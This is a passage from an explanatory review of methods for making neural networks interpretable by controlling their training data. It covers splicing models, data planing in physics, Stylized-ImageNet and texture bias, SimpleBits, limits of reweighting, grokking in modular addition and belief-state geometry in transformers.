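Two of the skipping features were new. One was a short stem loop, which forms when two nearby stretches of RNA pair up and leave a loop between them. The stems were five to seven base pairs long and rich in guanine (G) and cytosine (C). The other was a long stretch with very little G. Both features appeared again when Liao and colleagues retrained the network with different initial weights and a different split between training and test data.

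To test the stem loops, they took an exon with a strong one and mutated a nucleotide on one side of the stem, then its partner on the other side, then both together. If the original pair was G and C, for example, the four versions would compare like this:

| Version | Nucleotides at the two sites | Stem | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | G, C | Intact | Mostly skipped |
| First site mutated | C, C | Disrupted | PSI much higher |
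| Second site mutated | G, G | Disrupted | PSI much higher |
| Both mutated | C, G | Restored | PSI close to the original |

The double mutant has the most sequence changes, yet its splicing was close to the original's. This is easier to explain by the stem than by the individual nucleotides. Biologists call the second change a compensatory mutation because it repairs the damage done by the first. Four other exons with stem loops showed the same pattern.

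To test the guanine-poor stretches, the researchers changed a single C in the middle of a stretch to a G. PSI rose markedly in the first exon and also increased in the three others they tried. This test is weaker because it has no equivalent of the double mutant, so the new G could have affected splicing by creating or destroying some other pattern. The researchers excluded mutations that noticeably changed the strengths of other filters, but this only guards against changes to patterns the network had learned.

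Both tests used exons chosen because the relevant filter was especially active in them. The results are good evidence that the features are real and act in the predicted direction. Because the tests covered only nine exons in total, they tell us less about how accurately the network estimates strengths across the whole dataset.

The mutation tests also couldn't rule out a measurement error. Preparing RNA for sequencing requires enzymes, and tightly folded or unusually unstructured stretches can impede them. If the enzymes often failed on copies containing a stem loop, the exon would appear to be skipped more often than it was. The mutation tests relied on enzymes too, so they could have reproduced the error. Liao and colleagues therefore checked the raw read counts. If the enzymes failed, there would be fewer inclusion reads but no change in skipping reads, because skipped copies don't contain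 the exon. Real skipping should also increase skipping reads, and they found this increase.

Even in this network, some filters needed further analysis. There are about 10¹⁸ possible 30-nucleotide sequences, too many to list, so the researchers ran the guanine-poor filter on a sample of exons to work out what it detected. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, a post-hoc method that divides an output among the inputs, to show how much each nucleotide contributed.

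### The recurrent network and the transformer

Before designing their own network, Liao and colleagues trained three existing kinds of model on the same data: one that scored short subsequences, a recurrent network, and a transformer, the architecture used in most large language models. The recurrent network and the transformer predicted splicing better than the scoring method, so they had presumably learned something that it had not. But the researchers were "unable to pinpoint which specific features contribute to the improved predictions". Their own network later achieved comparable accuracy.

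The recurrent network and the transformer were trained on the controlled data, in which introns and splice sites never varied and exons contained no protein code. This alone did not make these standard networks easy to interpret. The researchers could explain a network's predictions only after they also changed the architecture, the order of training and the penalties.

This evidence is limited because the researchers described their own failure to explain the two networks and did not score interpretability. Someone with better post-hoc tools might have explained more, but that would be little help to a developer who restricts the data to avoid difficult post-hoc analysis.

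*A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024), which concerns the control of gene activity rather than splicing, supports the same conclusion. It describes a penalty that encourages a network's filters to represent clean, distinct patterns. Adding this penalty to a standard convolutional network led its first-layer filters to show relevant patterns without redundancy. This change to the training objective made those filters readable without restricting the data.

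The controlled data probably made a simple architecture sufficient. Liao and colleagues' network can only add strengths, except when patterns combine within a single filter. The recurrent network and the transformer could have learned strong interactions between distant patterns in the exon, but their accuracy was similar. This is some evidence that such interactions add little when the exon's surroundings are fixed. In natural genes, the same exon might respond differently depending on its splice sites and introns, so adding strengths might not work as well.

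Liao and colleagues varied the architecture while keeping the data the same, so their experiment shows that the architecture mattered but not how much the data contributed. Separating the two effects would require training the same readable network on natural exons too, then comparing the two versions' accuracy and the quality of their explanations.

### Transfer to other splicing datasets

A network trained on random exons in one artificial gene may have learned rules that apply only to that gene. It also could not learn how the splice sites and introns affect splicing, because these never varied in its training data.

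Liao and colleagues tested the network on several splicing datasets from other laboratories. These used versions of particular human exons, with different splice sites, introns and neighbouring exons, in different cell lines. The network predicted their splicing well, which is strong evidence that it had not merely learned the peculiarities of the reporters it was trained on.

Liao and colleagues first stretched or compressed the network's position terms to fit exons of other lengths, and added one correction for each dataset, which in effect changes the basal strength B. This single number stands in for everything that the network couldn't learn about the new surroundings and cells. It fully accounts for stronger splice sites only if they add the same amount to the total for every exon. The good results suggest that a constant shift was a decent approximation in these datasets.

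The tests therefore support the claim that the network can predict how exons compare with one another in new surroundings, once researchers have set the correction using measurements from those surroundings. Predicting the PSI of an exon in an untested gene would be harder. The researchers also excluded exons with insertions or deletions, and exons with changes in the first or last three nucleotides, where the exon meets its splice sites.

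Some influences on splicing lie entirely outside the exon. Human introns contain many copies of a repeated sequence called *Alu*. *RNA structure in alternative splicing regulation* explains that an *Alu* in the intron before an exon can pair with one in the intron after it, leaving the exon in a loop that the cell skips. This happens in the human gene *TBXT*, where one of the paired *Alu* copies is found only in humans and other apes. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Alu-mediated RNA duplexes are associated with widespread exon skipping across primate transcriptomes*, link such pairing to widespread skipping. Analyzing Liao and colleagues' network could not reveal this mechanism, because every reporter had the same introns.

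### Models trained on exons from the genome

Later researchers have let more of the surroundings vary. In *Generative Design of Cell Type-Specific RNA Splicing Elements for Programmable Gene Regulation*, Chen, Jim and colleagues (2025) put 46,372 natural human exons into an artificial gene, each with at least 75 nucleotides of the intron before it and 30 of the intron after it. They kept the outer exons the same and measured splicing in 43 cell lines, so cell type varied as well.

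Their deep network's predictions for new sequences had a correlation of 0.695 with the measured PSI, or 0.730 when the network also received data on which genes were active in each cell line. For cell lines that weren't in its training data, the correlation was 0.866 without the gene-activity data and 0.919 with it. These correlations aren't comparable with Liao and colleagues' results, because the exons and the prediction task are different.

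To explain the differences between cell types, Chen and colleagues studied mutations in living cells. They chose 15 exons with unusual splicing in KELLY, a neuroblastoma cell line, and changed every nucleotide in each exon and the adjoining introns, one at a time. Four out of five changes altered PSI by less than 0.1, while 2.5 per cent altered it by more than 0.5. In one exon, an important region matched the binding site of RBFOX1, a protein that regulates splicing in neurons. The *RBFOX1* gene was more active in KELLY than in any other line measured. A network trained only on HeLa cells can't learn how splicing changes with the amount of this protein.

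The explanation was incomplete, though, because the line with the second-highest *RBFOX1* activity mostly skipped the exon. The researchers found candidate proteins for four of the 15 exons. Six others had important regions that matched no known binding protein, and in the remaining five the only important regions were the splice sites.

Chen and colleagues also found that the artificial gene's background, although constant, could itself alter splicing. In 4.5 per cent of their sequences, the cells mainly used a splice site other than the annotated one, and the researchers attribute such departures to the new surroundings. Liao and colleagues' filtering would have removed many such cases from their data.

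Training directly on the genome removes the artificial background but brings back the difficulties that Liao and colleagues wanted to avoid. *Generative modeling for RNA splicing predictions and design* (Wu, Maus and colleagues, 2025) trained a model called TrASPr on exons from six human tissues. The stretch of gene around each exon was 181 to 329,227 nucleotides long. For any two tissues, only a few hundred exons typically differed significantly in inclusion, while hundreds of proteins could be responsible for the differences.

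Rather than process the whole stretch, TrASPr has four transformers, each centred on one of the splice sites of the exon and its neighbours. It also receives measurements such as the lengths of exons and introns. Wu and colleagues compared it with two convolutional networks: SpliceAI, which predicts splice sites without regard to tissue, and Pangolin, which adapts SpliceAI's design to particular tissues. The correlations between predicted and measured PSI were:

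| Model | All test exons | Exons that differ between tissues |
|---|---|---|
| SpliceAI | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Pangolin | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| TrASPr | 0.83 | 0.68 |

TrASPr predicts natural splicing fairly well without a controlled dataset. Its design also relies on biological knowledge, but its predictions are harder to explain because a transformer's output is not a sum of named patterns. Wu and colleagues compared its predictions with existing experiments that mutated sequences or reduced the amounts of particular proteins. They also targeted some of its predicted regulatory sequences in cells to test them.

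Another way to examine such models is to simulate mutations. *Decoding exon inclusion in the human brain reveals more divergent splicing mechanisms* does this with a network trained on brain cells. It simulates changes to the sequences around 9,929 exons and compares the effects of changes in the exon itself with those in neighbouring exons. The comparison is needed because a network trained on natural genes can use the neighbouring exons to make its prediction. Liao and colleagues had prevented this by making the neighbouring exons identical.

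Researchers can also hold the background sequence constant after training. *PoolParty*, which presents software for designing DNA sequences, includes an experiment on SpliceAI. The researchers inserted competing splice sites of different strengths at different distances from a natural one, recorded how SpliceAI's prediction for the natural site changed, and fitted a simple mathematical model to the results. This gives a readable account of one aspect of SpliceAI's behaviour without retraining, but it applies only to the kinds of sequence in the experiment.

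Natural data can sometimes provide a partial control. In *SeqMaestro*, Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026) built small, readable models, such as decision trees, for four questions about DNA and RNA. One question concerned a chemical mark on the proteins that package DNA. When a cell copies its DNA, the mark is diluted by half and then recovers, faster in some places than in others. The researchers compared the fastest and slowest segments from the same 1,362 marked regions, so that both groups had the same broad surroundings. A decision tree distinguished them with a score of 0.839, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A large collection of decision trees, which is harder to interpret, did not do meaningfully better on any of the four questions.

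Choosing segments from the same regions removes differences between regions without synthesising anything. Liao and colleagues made the nucleotides within a segment independent by drawing them at random. Choosing segments from the same regions does not do this, so a pattern that the tree uses may be a proxy for another that tends to occur beside it.

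## Removing one variable by reweighting or randomising it

A researcher can estimate how much a task depends on a variable by making that variable useless in the training data, training a new network on it and comparing its accuracy with the original network's. If accuracy barely changes, a network can do the task without the variable, whereas a fall to chance means that nothing else in the data could replace it. Particle physicists were early users of this method because they often know from theory which variables should matter and want to know whether a network has found anything else.

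### Data planing

Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2017), in *What is the Machine Learning?*, call the method data planing, after the woodworking technique for smoothing a surface. Their networks distinguish signal (collisions that involve a particle of interest) from background (similar-looking collisions that don't). To plane a variable x, they give each collision the weight

w = C / p(x | class),

where p(x | class) is how common that value of x is within the collision's own class, and C is a constant. In practice they sort the collisions into bins and use the number in each bin. Both classes then have the same flat distribution of x, so x alone can't distinguish them.

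Suppose x has two values, low and high. Of 100 signal collisions, 80 are low and 20 are high, and of 100 background collisions, 20 are low and 80 are high. Calling every low collision "signal" and every high one "background" is 80 per cent accurate. The weights are 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 for the common combinations and 1 / 0.2 = 5 for the rare ones. This gives each of the four groups a total weight of 100, and the same rule's accuracy falls to 50 per cent.

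Puli and colleagues' weights, p(y) / p(y | z), would have the same proportions as planing's here, because low and high are equally common overall. When one is more common, their weights preserve the variable's overall distribution, while planing flattens it.

Weighting also reduces the effective number of examples. A standard estimate of this number is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the 100 signal collisions, this is 200² / (80 × 1.25² + 20 × 5²) = 40,000 / 625 = 64. If the split were 90 to 10, the 100 collisions would count as 36, and at 99 to 1 they would count as about 4. So planing a strongly predictive variable can lower accuracy partly because the new network has less data to learn from. To allow for this, a researcher could compare the new network with one trained on an unweighted sample of the same effective size.

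Chang and colleagues report their results as AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen signal collision a higher score than a randomly chosen background one. Guessing gives 0.5. They trained a linear network, which can only add up weighted inputs, and a deep network with three hidden layers of 50 neurons. After planing, the scores were:

| Data | Planed variables | Linear network | Deep network |
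|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points | Radius | 0.610 | 0.610 |
| Artificial points | Radius and third coordinate | 0.508 | 0.500 |
| Z′ that interacts like a photon | Mass | 0.506 | 0.494 |
| Left-handed Z′ | Mass | 0.627 | 0.626 |
| Left-handed Z′ | Mass and rapidity difference | 0.524 | 0.532 |

The artificial points had three coordinates. Background points were spread evenly. The density of signal points jumped at the edge of a circle in the first two coordinates and changed steadily along the third. After the researchers planed the radius, the deep network did no better than the linear one, so the remaining difference between the classes was linear. Planing the third coordinate as well removed that difference.

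The other rows come from simulated collisions that produce an electron and a positron, either through a photon or through a hypothetical heavy particle called the Z′. The networks received the energy E and momentum p of the electron and positron. According to theory, the best variable for distinguishing the two processes is the invariant mass m, where m² = (E₁ + E₂)² − |p₁ + p₂|² in units where the speed of light is 1. With a Z′, m clusters around the particle's mass, while with a photon it has no such peak. A linear network can't compute m from these inputs.

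If the Z′ interacts with other particles in the same way as a photon, mass should be the only difference, and planing it did reduce both networks to guessing. This corrected a misleading result from another test, which seemed to show differences besides mass. In that test, the linear network did worse than the deep network even when the researchers gave it the mass as an extra input, because a linear network can apply only one cut-off to the mass and isolating a peak requires two.

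If only left-handed particles interact with the Z′, theory predicts a clue besides mass, and the AUC was still about 0.63 after planing mass. Much of the remaining information came from rapidity, which describes how a particle moves along the direction of the beam. The electron usually had a larger absolute rapidity than the positron. Planing both mass and the difference in absolute rapidity brought the AUC scores close to 0.5. Chang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the remaining gap came from physics or from noise from the bins.

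These results describe the information in the data. Applying them to a particular network requires assuming, as Chang and colleagues do, that a deep enough network with ample training uses nearly all of the available information. A drop in performance after planing mass shows that mass was useful, but the original network might still have relied on something correlated with it.

### Variables correlated with the planed one

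This problem is common in the study of jets, the narrow sprays of particles that collisions produce. *Jet-Images* (2015), an early use of the method, reweighted jets so that three variables physicists already measured (mass, momentum across the beam, and how well the jet divides into narrower sprays) no longer distinguished signal from background. Any remaining ability to separate the classes had to come from something else. As a check, it also compared networks on jets from a small window where the three variables hardly varied.

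*Mass Agnostic Jet Taggers* (2019) reports that planing jet mass made a neural network worse at separating signal from background. Its AUC fell to 0.778, nearly 11 per cent lower than for the same architecture trained on unweighted data. When both networks were set to keep half of the signal, the planed network's background rejection was lower by a factor of nearly three.

Planing away mass also affected other variables. One measure of jet structure had distinguished signal from background mainly because it was correlated with mass, and it became much less useful after planing. So the fall in AUC measures the combined value of mass and everything that was predictive only through mass. Another measure separated the classes better after planing, which can happen if two effects had previously cancelled. For example, signal jets might score higher than background jets of equal mass, but also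 tend to have masses at which scores are low.

Reweighting also doesn't guarantee that a network's output is independent of the variable. As Puli and colleagues' brightness example showed, a network can respond to a mixture of the label and the nuisance variable even when the two are independent in training. *Interaction networks for the identification of boosted H→bb̄ decays* (2019) compares reweighting with two other ways of removing dependence on mass, and the best was a correction applied to the network's output after training. On a score that rises as the selection of background jets depends less on mass, the correction reached about 29,000, against 125 for adversarial training, which penalises a network when the mass can be predicted from its output. The corrected network's accuracy was 93.2 per cent, against 94.6 per cent.

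The choice of test data matters for the same reason. Chang and colleagues measured AUC on planed test data, which shows how much information remains without the variable. In normal use, as *DisCo Fever* (2020) notes, new collisions can't be weighted because their class is unknown. The network receives data in which mass is still correlated with class, and its accuracy may differ.

### Random textures in photographs

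With pictures, a developer can sometimes randomise a variable directly instead of reweighting the data. The best-known example is Stylized-ImageNet, which Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues introduced in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). They used a style-transfer program to give each ImageNet photograph the texture of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. A picture of a lemur might keep the lemur's outline but have the brushwork of a seascape. Texture still varied between pictures, but it no longer helped to predict the category.

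They checked this with networks that can only combine evidence from small patches of a picture and can't use the arrangement of the patches. The table gives the percentage of test pictures for which the correct category was among a network's top five guesses:

| Largest patch | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 pixels | 70.0 | 10.0 |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 80.3 | 29.3 |
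| 33 × 33 pixels | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| No such limit (ResNet-50) | 92.9 | 79.0 |

The network with the smallest patches lost 60 percentage points, while the ordinary ResNet-50 lost 14. This is strong evidence that style transfer removed most of the useful local information, but weaker evidence about texture in particular, because style transfer also changes colours and can damage fine contours.

The ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs got only 16.4 per cent of the stylised ones right, while the one trained on stylised photographs got 82.6 per cent of the ordinary ones right. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a network on both sets and then fine-tuned it on ordinary photographs. Its first guess was correct slightly more often than the original network's (76.7 against 76.1 per cent), and it was better at locating objects. But texture was predictive again during fine-tuning, so these gains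 don't show how well a network does without texture.

The most famous result came from 1,280 composite pictures, each with the shape of one object and the texture of another. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 22 per cent of the ordinary ResNet-50's answers matched the shape, compared with 96 per cent of people's. Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised the network's figure to 81 per cent.

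Later work has cast doubt on this measure. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, in which Burgert and colleagues suppressed one cue at a time, also points out that people in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons of the categories' silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background of the composites, without any retraining, raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as stylised training did on the original composites. A rise from 22 to 81 per cent therefore doesn't establish that a network has learned to represent shape better.

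Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that many of the composites are hard to recognise. When 88 people named the shapes and textures, their agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The shape-bias score also doesn't show how often a network recognises either cue. A network that identifies 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80 and 20 per cent.

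Kim and colleagues made new pictures that contain only a shape or only a texture. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on these, compared with 0.77 on the old composites (0.5 means no preference). However, they took the shapes from ten categories with distinctive outlines and the textures from ten others with distinctive surfaces, so the near-even result may partly reflect their choice of categories. In their comparison, three networks trained with methods that set shape against texture, including stylisation, had a significantly higher preference for shape on the new pictures but not on the old composites.

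Whether convolutional networks are biased towards texture isn't settled. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) measures accuracy separately on pictures with the texture smoothed away and pictures cut into shuffled pieces, and still finds a texture bias. Burgert and colleagues find that the answer depends on the subject matter. Smoothing away texture did little harm to networks that classified everyday photographs, but considerable harm to those that classified aerial and satellite images, where a category may be little more than a pattern of fields. Training also matters, since a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62 per cent of its accuracy after they shuffled a six-by-six grid of pieces, compared with 28 per cent for the standard one. The dispute doesn't affect the comparison of patch sizes on Stylized-ImageNet, because that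 comparison doesn't use the composites.

### How much of a variable remains after training

The style-transfer program gave Geirhos and colleagues only rough control over their pictures. Hermann and Lampinen generated every combination of shape, texture and colour, and could compare what a network's activations contained before and after training. Even before training, the upper layers contained a good deal of information, and probes recovered colour best, then shape, then texture. In another dataset, each picture showed a large letter made of copies of a small one. A probe on the last convolutional layer of an untrained network identified either letter more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 4 per cent by chance.

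Training increased the information about the relevant variable unless it was already at its maximum. In AlexNet, one of the two image networks trained, probes still recovered some information about the irrelevant variables, but less from each later layer, as before training. This suggests that a variable can remain in a network's activations because the initial weights preserved it, even if it was never useful in training.

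When two variables predicted the label equally well, the networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. Probes had recovered the variables from untrained networks in the same order, so a researcher may be able to predict which of two redundant variables a network will favour by probing it before training.

Hermann and Lampinen also varied the strength of an unwanted correlation while keeping the relevant variable perfectly predictive. At a correlation of 0.5, for example, half of all triangles were red and the rest were randomly given one of the other colours. Training suppressed the correlated variable by about the same amount over most of the range. Probes recovered it better from the trained network than from an untrained one only when the correlation was 0.9, and then only slightly. This suggests that a developer need not balance a nuisance variable perfectly if the relevant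 one is easy to extract and always predictive. Imperfect balancing is riskier if the relevant variable is difficult or unreliable, as in the strings of ones and zeros, where the network relied more on an easy variable than on a more accurate one.

### The cost of a varying background

If a developer randomises the background of each picture, the network has to learn from examples that the background doesn't matter. In *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021), D'Amario, Srivastava and colleagues measured how much this slows learning. They trained networks on training sets of different sizes, plotted test accuracy against the number of examples, and measured data efficiency as the area under the curve.

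In the most realistic test, a network had to identify the breed of a dog. The researchers assumed that breeds and backgrounds were nearly uncorrelated. They compared the original photographs with four altered versions. In the first, they blanked the background. In the second, they also centred the dog, and in the third, they also scaled it to half the size of the picture. In the fourth, they cropped the picture to the dog and enlarged it. Blanking the background improved data efficiency, and cropping improved it further. Centring and scaling the dog made hardly any difference once the background was blank. Learning to ignore the background therefore took more examples than learning to cope with dogs of different sizes in different places.

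Their simplest experiment helps to explain why. Each example had 30 informative numbers, to which the researchers added irrelevant random ones. A linear network with more weights than examples can fit the data in many ways, and the usual solution chooses the smallest weights. This solution depends on the data only through the products between pairs of examples, which form a matrix XXᵀ. Adding k independent random inputs with variance σ² changes it to approximately

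XXᵀ + kσ²I,

where I is the identity matrix. The reason is that each example's random inputs match themselves but not those of other examples. The extra term has the same effect as a penalty on large weights. With 1,000 irrelevant inputs of standard deviation 0.1, its strength is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. A developer normally tunes such a penalty, but here the number of irrelevant inputs fixes it. It sometimes improves accuracy on noisy data, but D'Amario and colleagues found that it usually did harm.

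Extra inputs that repeated relevant information, such as the added pixels in an enlarged picture, did no harm and partly offset the harm from irrelevant ones. The published version, *The Data Efficiency of Deep Learning Is Degraded by Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2022), adds that the harm grew with the variance of the noise. A developer who randomises a background may therefore want to limit how widely it varies. Blanking the background takes less training data than randomising it but, as the two-weight example showed, leaves the network's response to other backgrounds undetermined.

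### Simplifying pictures automatically

All these methods require someone to name the variable. Schirrmeister, Hooker and colleagues (2022) instead introduced SimpleBits in *When Less Is More*, which trains a second network to remove as much as it can from each picture while leaving enough to learn the task.

The method needs a numerical measure of simplicity. Schirrmeister and colleagues used a generative model, a network trained on millions of small photographs to estimate how probable a picture is. Such models tend to assign higher probability to visually simple pictures, which therefore need fewer bits to encode. The measure is the number of bits per value, −log₂ p(x) / d, where p(x) is the probability of the picture and d is the number of values in it. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so reducing the measure by one reduces the encoding by 3,072 bits.

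At each step of training, the second network simplifies a batch of pictures, and the classifier takes a trial step using the simplified versions. The researchers then measure the updated classifier's errors on the original pictures as well as the simplified ones. The second network's total loss is

λ × (bits in the simplified pictures) + (classification errors),

and a larger λ forces greater simplification. The originals are essential to this test. If only errors on simplified pictures counted, the second network could turn every picture of a class into the same picture, and the classifier would learn nothing useful.

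The researchers first tried pictures with known distractions. When each picture showed a handwritten digit next to an item of clothing and the task was to name the digit, the clothing almost disappeared from the simplified pictures. Random noise added to digits disappeared too. In another test, horizontal or vertical stripes covered photographs, and the label was the direction of the stripes. The simplified pictures kept only the tips of the vertical stripes, because the presence or absence of a tip was enough to identify the direction.

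As the stripes show, the method finds something that is sufficient for the task and takes few bits to encode. A classifier trained on the full pictures may use more than this, such as the whole length of the stripes or their spacing. SimpleBits may also keep a shortcut, because a shortcut predicts the label and may need few bits. If a metal token on an X-ray revealed the hospital, the simplified X-ray might well keep the token. This could help a researcher notice a shortcut nobody had thought to look for.

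With ordinary photographs, more simplification lowered accuracy, especially on the more complex datasets. The method worked better when combined with dataset condensation, which replaces a whole training set with a few synthetic pictures per class. The researchers could make these pictures much simpler with little loss of accuracy compared with the unsimplified synthetic ones. For chest X-rays, the two condensed pictures for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) differed in a white region at the bottom of the lung, which is also what radiologists look for. This is encouraging, but the researchers could check the result because radiologists already knew which feature indicates the condition.

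### Proxies and combinations

If a developer names a variable but measures it imperfectly, part of its influence remains. Suppose 80 per cent of squares appear on grass and 80 per cent of circles on sand. The developer wants to remove the influence of the surface but records only whether the background is mostly green or mostly yellow, which matches the surface 90 per cent of the time. Then 74 per cent of squares have green backgrounds and 26 per cent have yellow ones, and these percentages are reversed for circles.

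After planing, green and yellow backgrounds are equally common for both shapes, so the recorded colour doesn't help predict the shape. But 97 per cent of squares with green backgrounds are on grass, compared with 31 per cent of squares with yellow backgrounds. Giving the two groups equal weight leaves 64 per cent of squares on grass, and 64 per cent of circles on sand. A network that recognises grass by its texture can therefore still guess the shape correctly 64 per cent of the time. Checking the correlation between recorded colour and shape would not reveal this, because that correlation is exactly zero.

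Combinations of variables can defeat planing even when every measurement is perfect. Suppose the label is A xor B, which is 1 when exactly one of A and B is 1:

| A | B | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the four rows are equally common, half of the examples with A = 1 have label 1, and so do half of those with A = 0. The same is true of B, so neither variable alone helps predict the label. Planing A gives every example the same weight, so the retrained network can still be 100 per cent accurate. Changing A always changes the answer of a network that has learned the rule, but A would seem irrelevant if judged by the loss of accuracy.

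Two nuisance variables can form a shortcut in the same way. Squares might usually be red on a light background or blue on a dark one, while circles are usually red on a dark background or blue on a light one. Colour and background would each be perfectly balanced between the shapes, but together they would predict the label.

Planing colour and background jointly would remove this shortcut, as long as each shape has some examples of every combination. If the pattern holds 90 per cent of the time, joint weights reduce the accuracy of the combined clue from 90 to 50 per cent, but they also shrink every 100 examples to an effective 36. If the pattern always holds, some combinations have no examples to weight. The developer also has to suspect the right pair. Ten variables form 45 pairs and 120 triples, and with 20 bins per variable, each triple needs 8,000 bins. Repainting every shape in a random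 colour, chosen independently of both its background and its label, avoids this search because colour then can't contribute to any combination.

Networks do learn rules of this kind. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments on strings of ones and zeros, the harder variable was an xor, with no linear correlation between the inputs and the label. Five-layer networks relied on it when the easier variable predicted the label poorly. Balancing the variables one at a time may therefore remove the easy shortcuts but leave a combination of variables as the easiest rule that still fits the data.

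## Artificial tasks in which every variable is known

An experimenter who writes the process that generates the data knows every variable in it, whereas a developer who balances colours and backgrounds in photographs can't be sure that no other combination of variables predicts the label. The experimenter can sometimes also work out from the process what a network ought to represent, including the number of dimensions and the shape of the surface, and compare this prediction with the trained network's activations.

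### Adding two numbers on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. The two numbers are the only variables, so there are 113² = 12,769 possible inputs. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of these inputs and tested it on the rest.

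The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 6 comes after 5. At first it memorised the training sums and failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network adds by rotating around a circle. The days of the week show the method on a smaller scale. If the days are numbered from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6 and spaced evenly around a circle, each day is 1/7 of a turn from the next. Saturday, day 5, is at 5/7 of a turn. Moving four days ahead adds 4/7, for a total of 9/7. That is one full turn plus 2/7, which is the position of day 2, Wednesday.

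The network represents a number a by the two values cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is 2π/7 in this example. It combines two numbers using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. For Saturday plus four, this gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22, the cosine of 102.9 degrees. The network then gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

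With a single frequency w, the neighbours of the correct answer also score quite highly. Adding the scores from a second frequency, here 2w, widens the gap:

| Answer | Score at w | Score at 2w | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Monday) | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 (Tuesday) | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 (Wednesday) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 (Thursday) | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 (Friday) | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
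| 5 (Saturday) | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 (Sunday) | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With 113 numbers and one frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998. The network used five frequencies.

Each frequency needs a cosine and a sine, so the proposed algorithm should use ten directions in the activations. Nanda and colleagues found that ten such directions accounted for nearly all the weights that turn the activity of the network's 512 neurons into scores. Along each direction, the predicted function of a + b explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance. Most neurons also closely followed a single frequency.

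The researchers then removed each of the five frequencies from the scores in turn, and each removal made the network's errors much worse. Removing everything except those frequencies reduced its loss, the error measure used in training, by 70 per cent. When they removed the ten directions from the neurons' activity, the network did worse than guessing. These results are unusually strong evidence for an explanation of a whole network.

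The small dataset made the analysis easier, because the researchers could measure the network's response to every possible input. But the data didn't determine which algorithm the network learned. Memorising the roughly 3,800 training sums would also fit the data perfectly, and without weight decay or a similar penalty the network never got beyond memorising. With weight decay, the circular algorithm formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while performance on the test sums hardly changed. The algorithm can also depend on the network's architecture. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that earlier research found other algorithms in networks without attention, the mechanism that transformers use to bring information forward from earlier tokens.

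### Beliefs about a hidden state

Unlike a sum, which has one correct answer, a sentence usually has many possible continuations, so a language model has to predict probabilities. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) studied this kind of prediction with hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token (for a language model, a word or part of a word) at each step. The best possible predictor keeps a probability for each hidden state and revises these probabilities, together called its belief, after every token.

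Their main example, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. State 1 usually emits A, state 2 usually emits B and state 3 usually emits C. The probabilities of emitting A and moving to each state are:

| Current state | Emits A, moves to 1 | Emits A, moves to 2 | Emits A, moves to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 |
| 2 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 |
| 3 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 |

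If η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and T is the table for the token that has just appeared, the new belief is

η′ = ηT / (sum of the entries of ηT).

Suppose the predictor starts with equal beliefs, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and receives an A. The columns of the table add up to 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. Multiplying by ⅓ gives 0.283, 0.025 and 0.025, and dividing by their total gives the new belief (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). Another A would raise the probability of state 1 to 0.975. If a B came next instead, the belief would become (0.36, 0.59, 0.05).

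The three probabilities add up to 1, so each belief is a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. The beliefs after all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales. Shai and colleagues could calculate this pattern from the process, so they knew what to look for in the network.

They trained a transformer to predict the next token and recorded the 64 activations of its final layer for every possible input sequence. They used linear regression to predict the three belief probabilities from these activations. The regression recovered the fractal, even when they fitted it to 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the predictions collapsed to the middle of the triangle, so the regression couldn't produce the fractal from unrelated activations.

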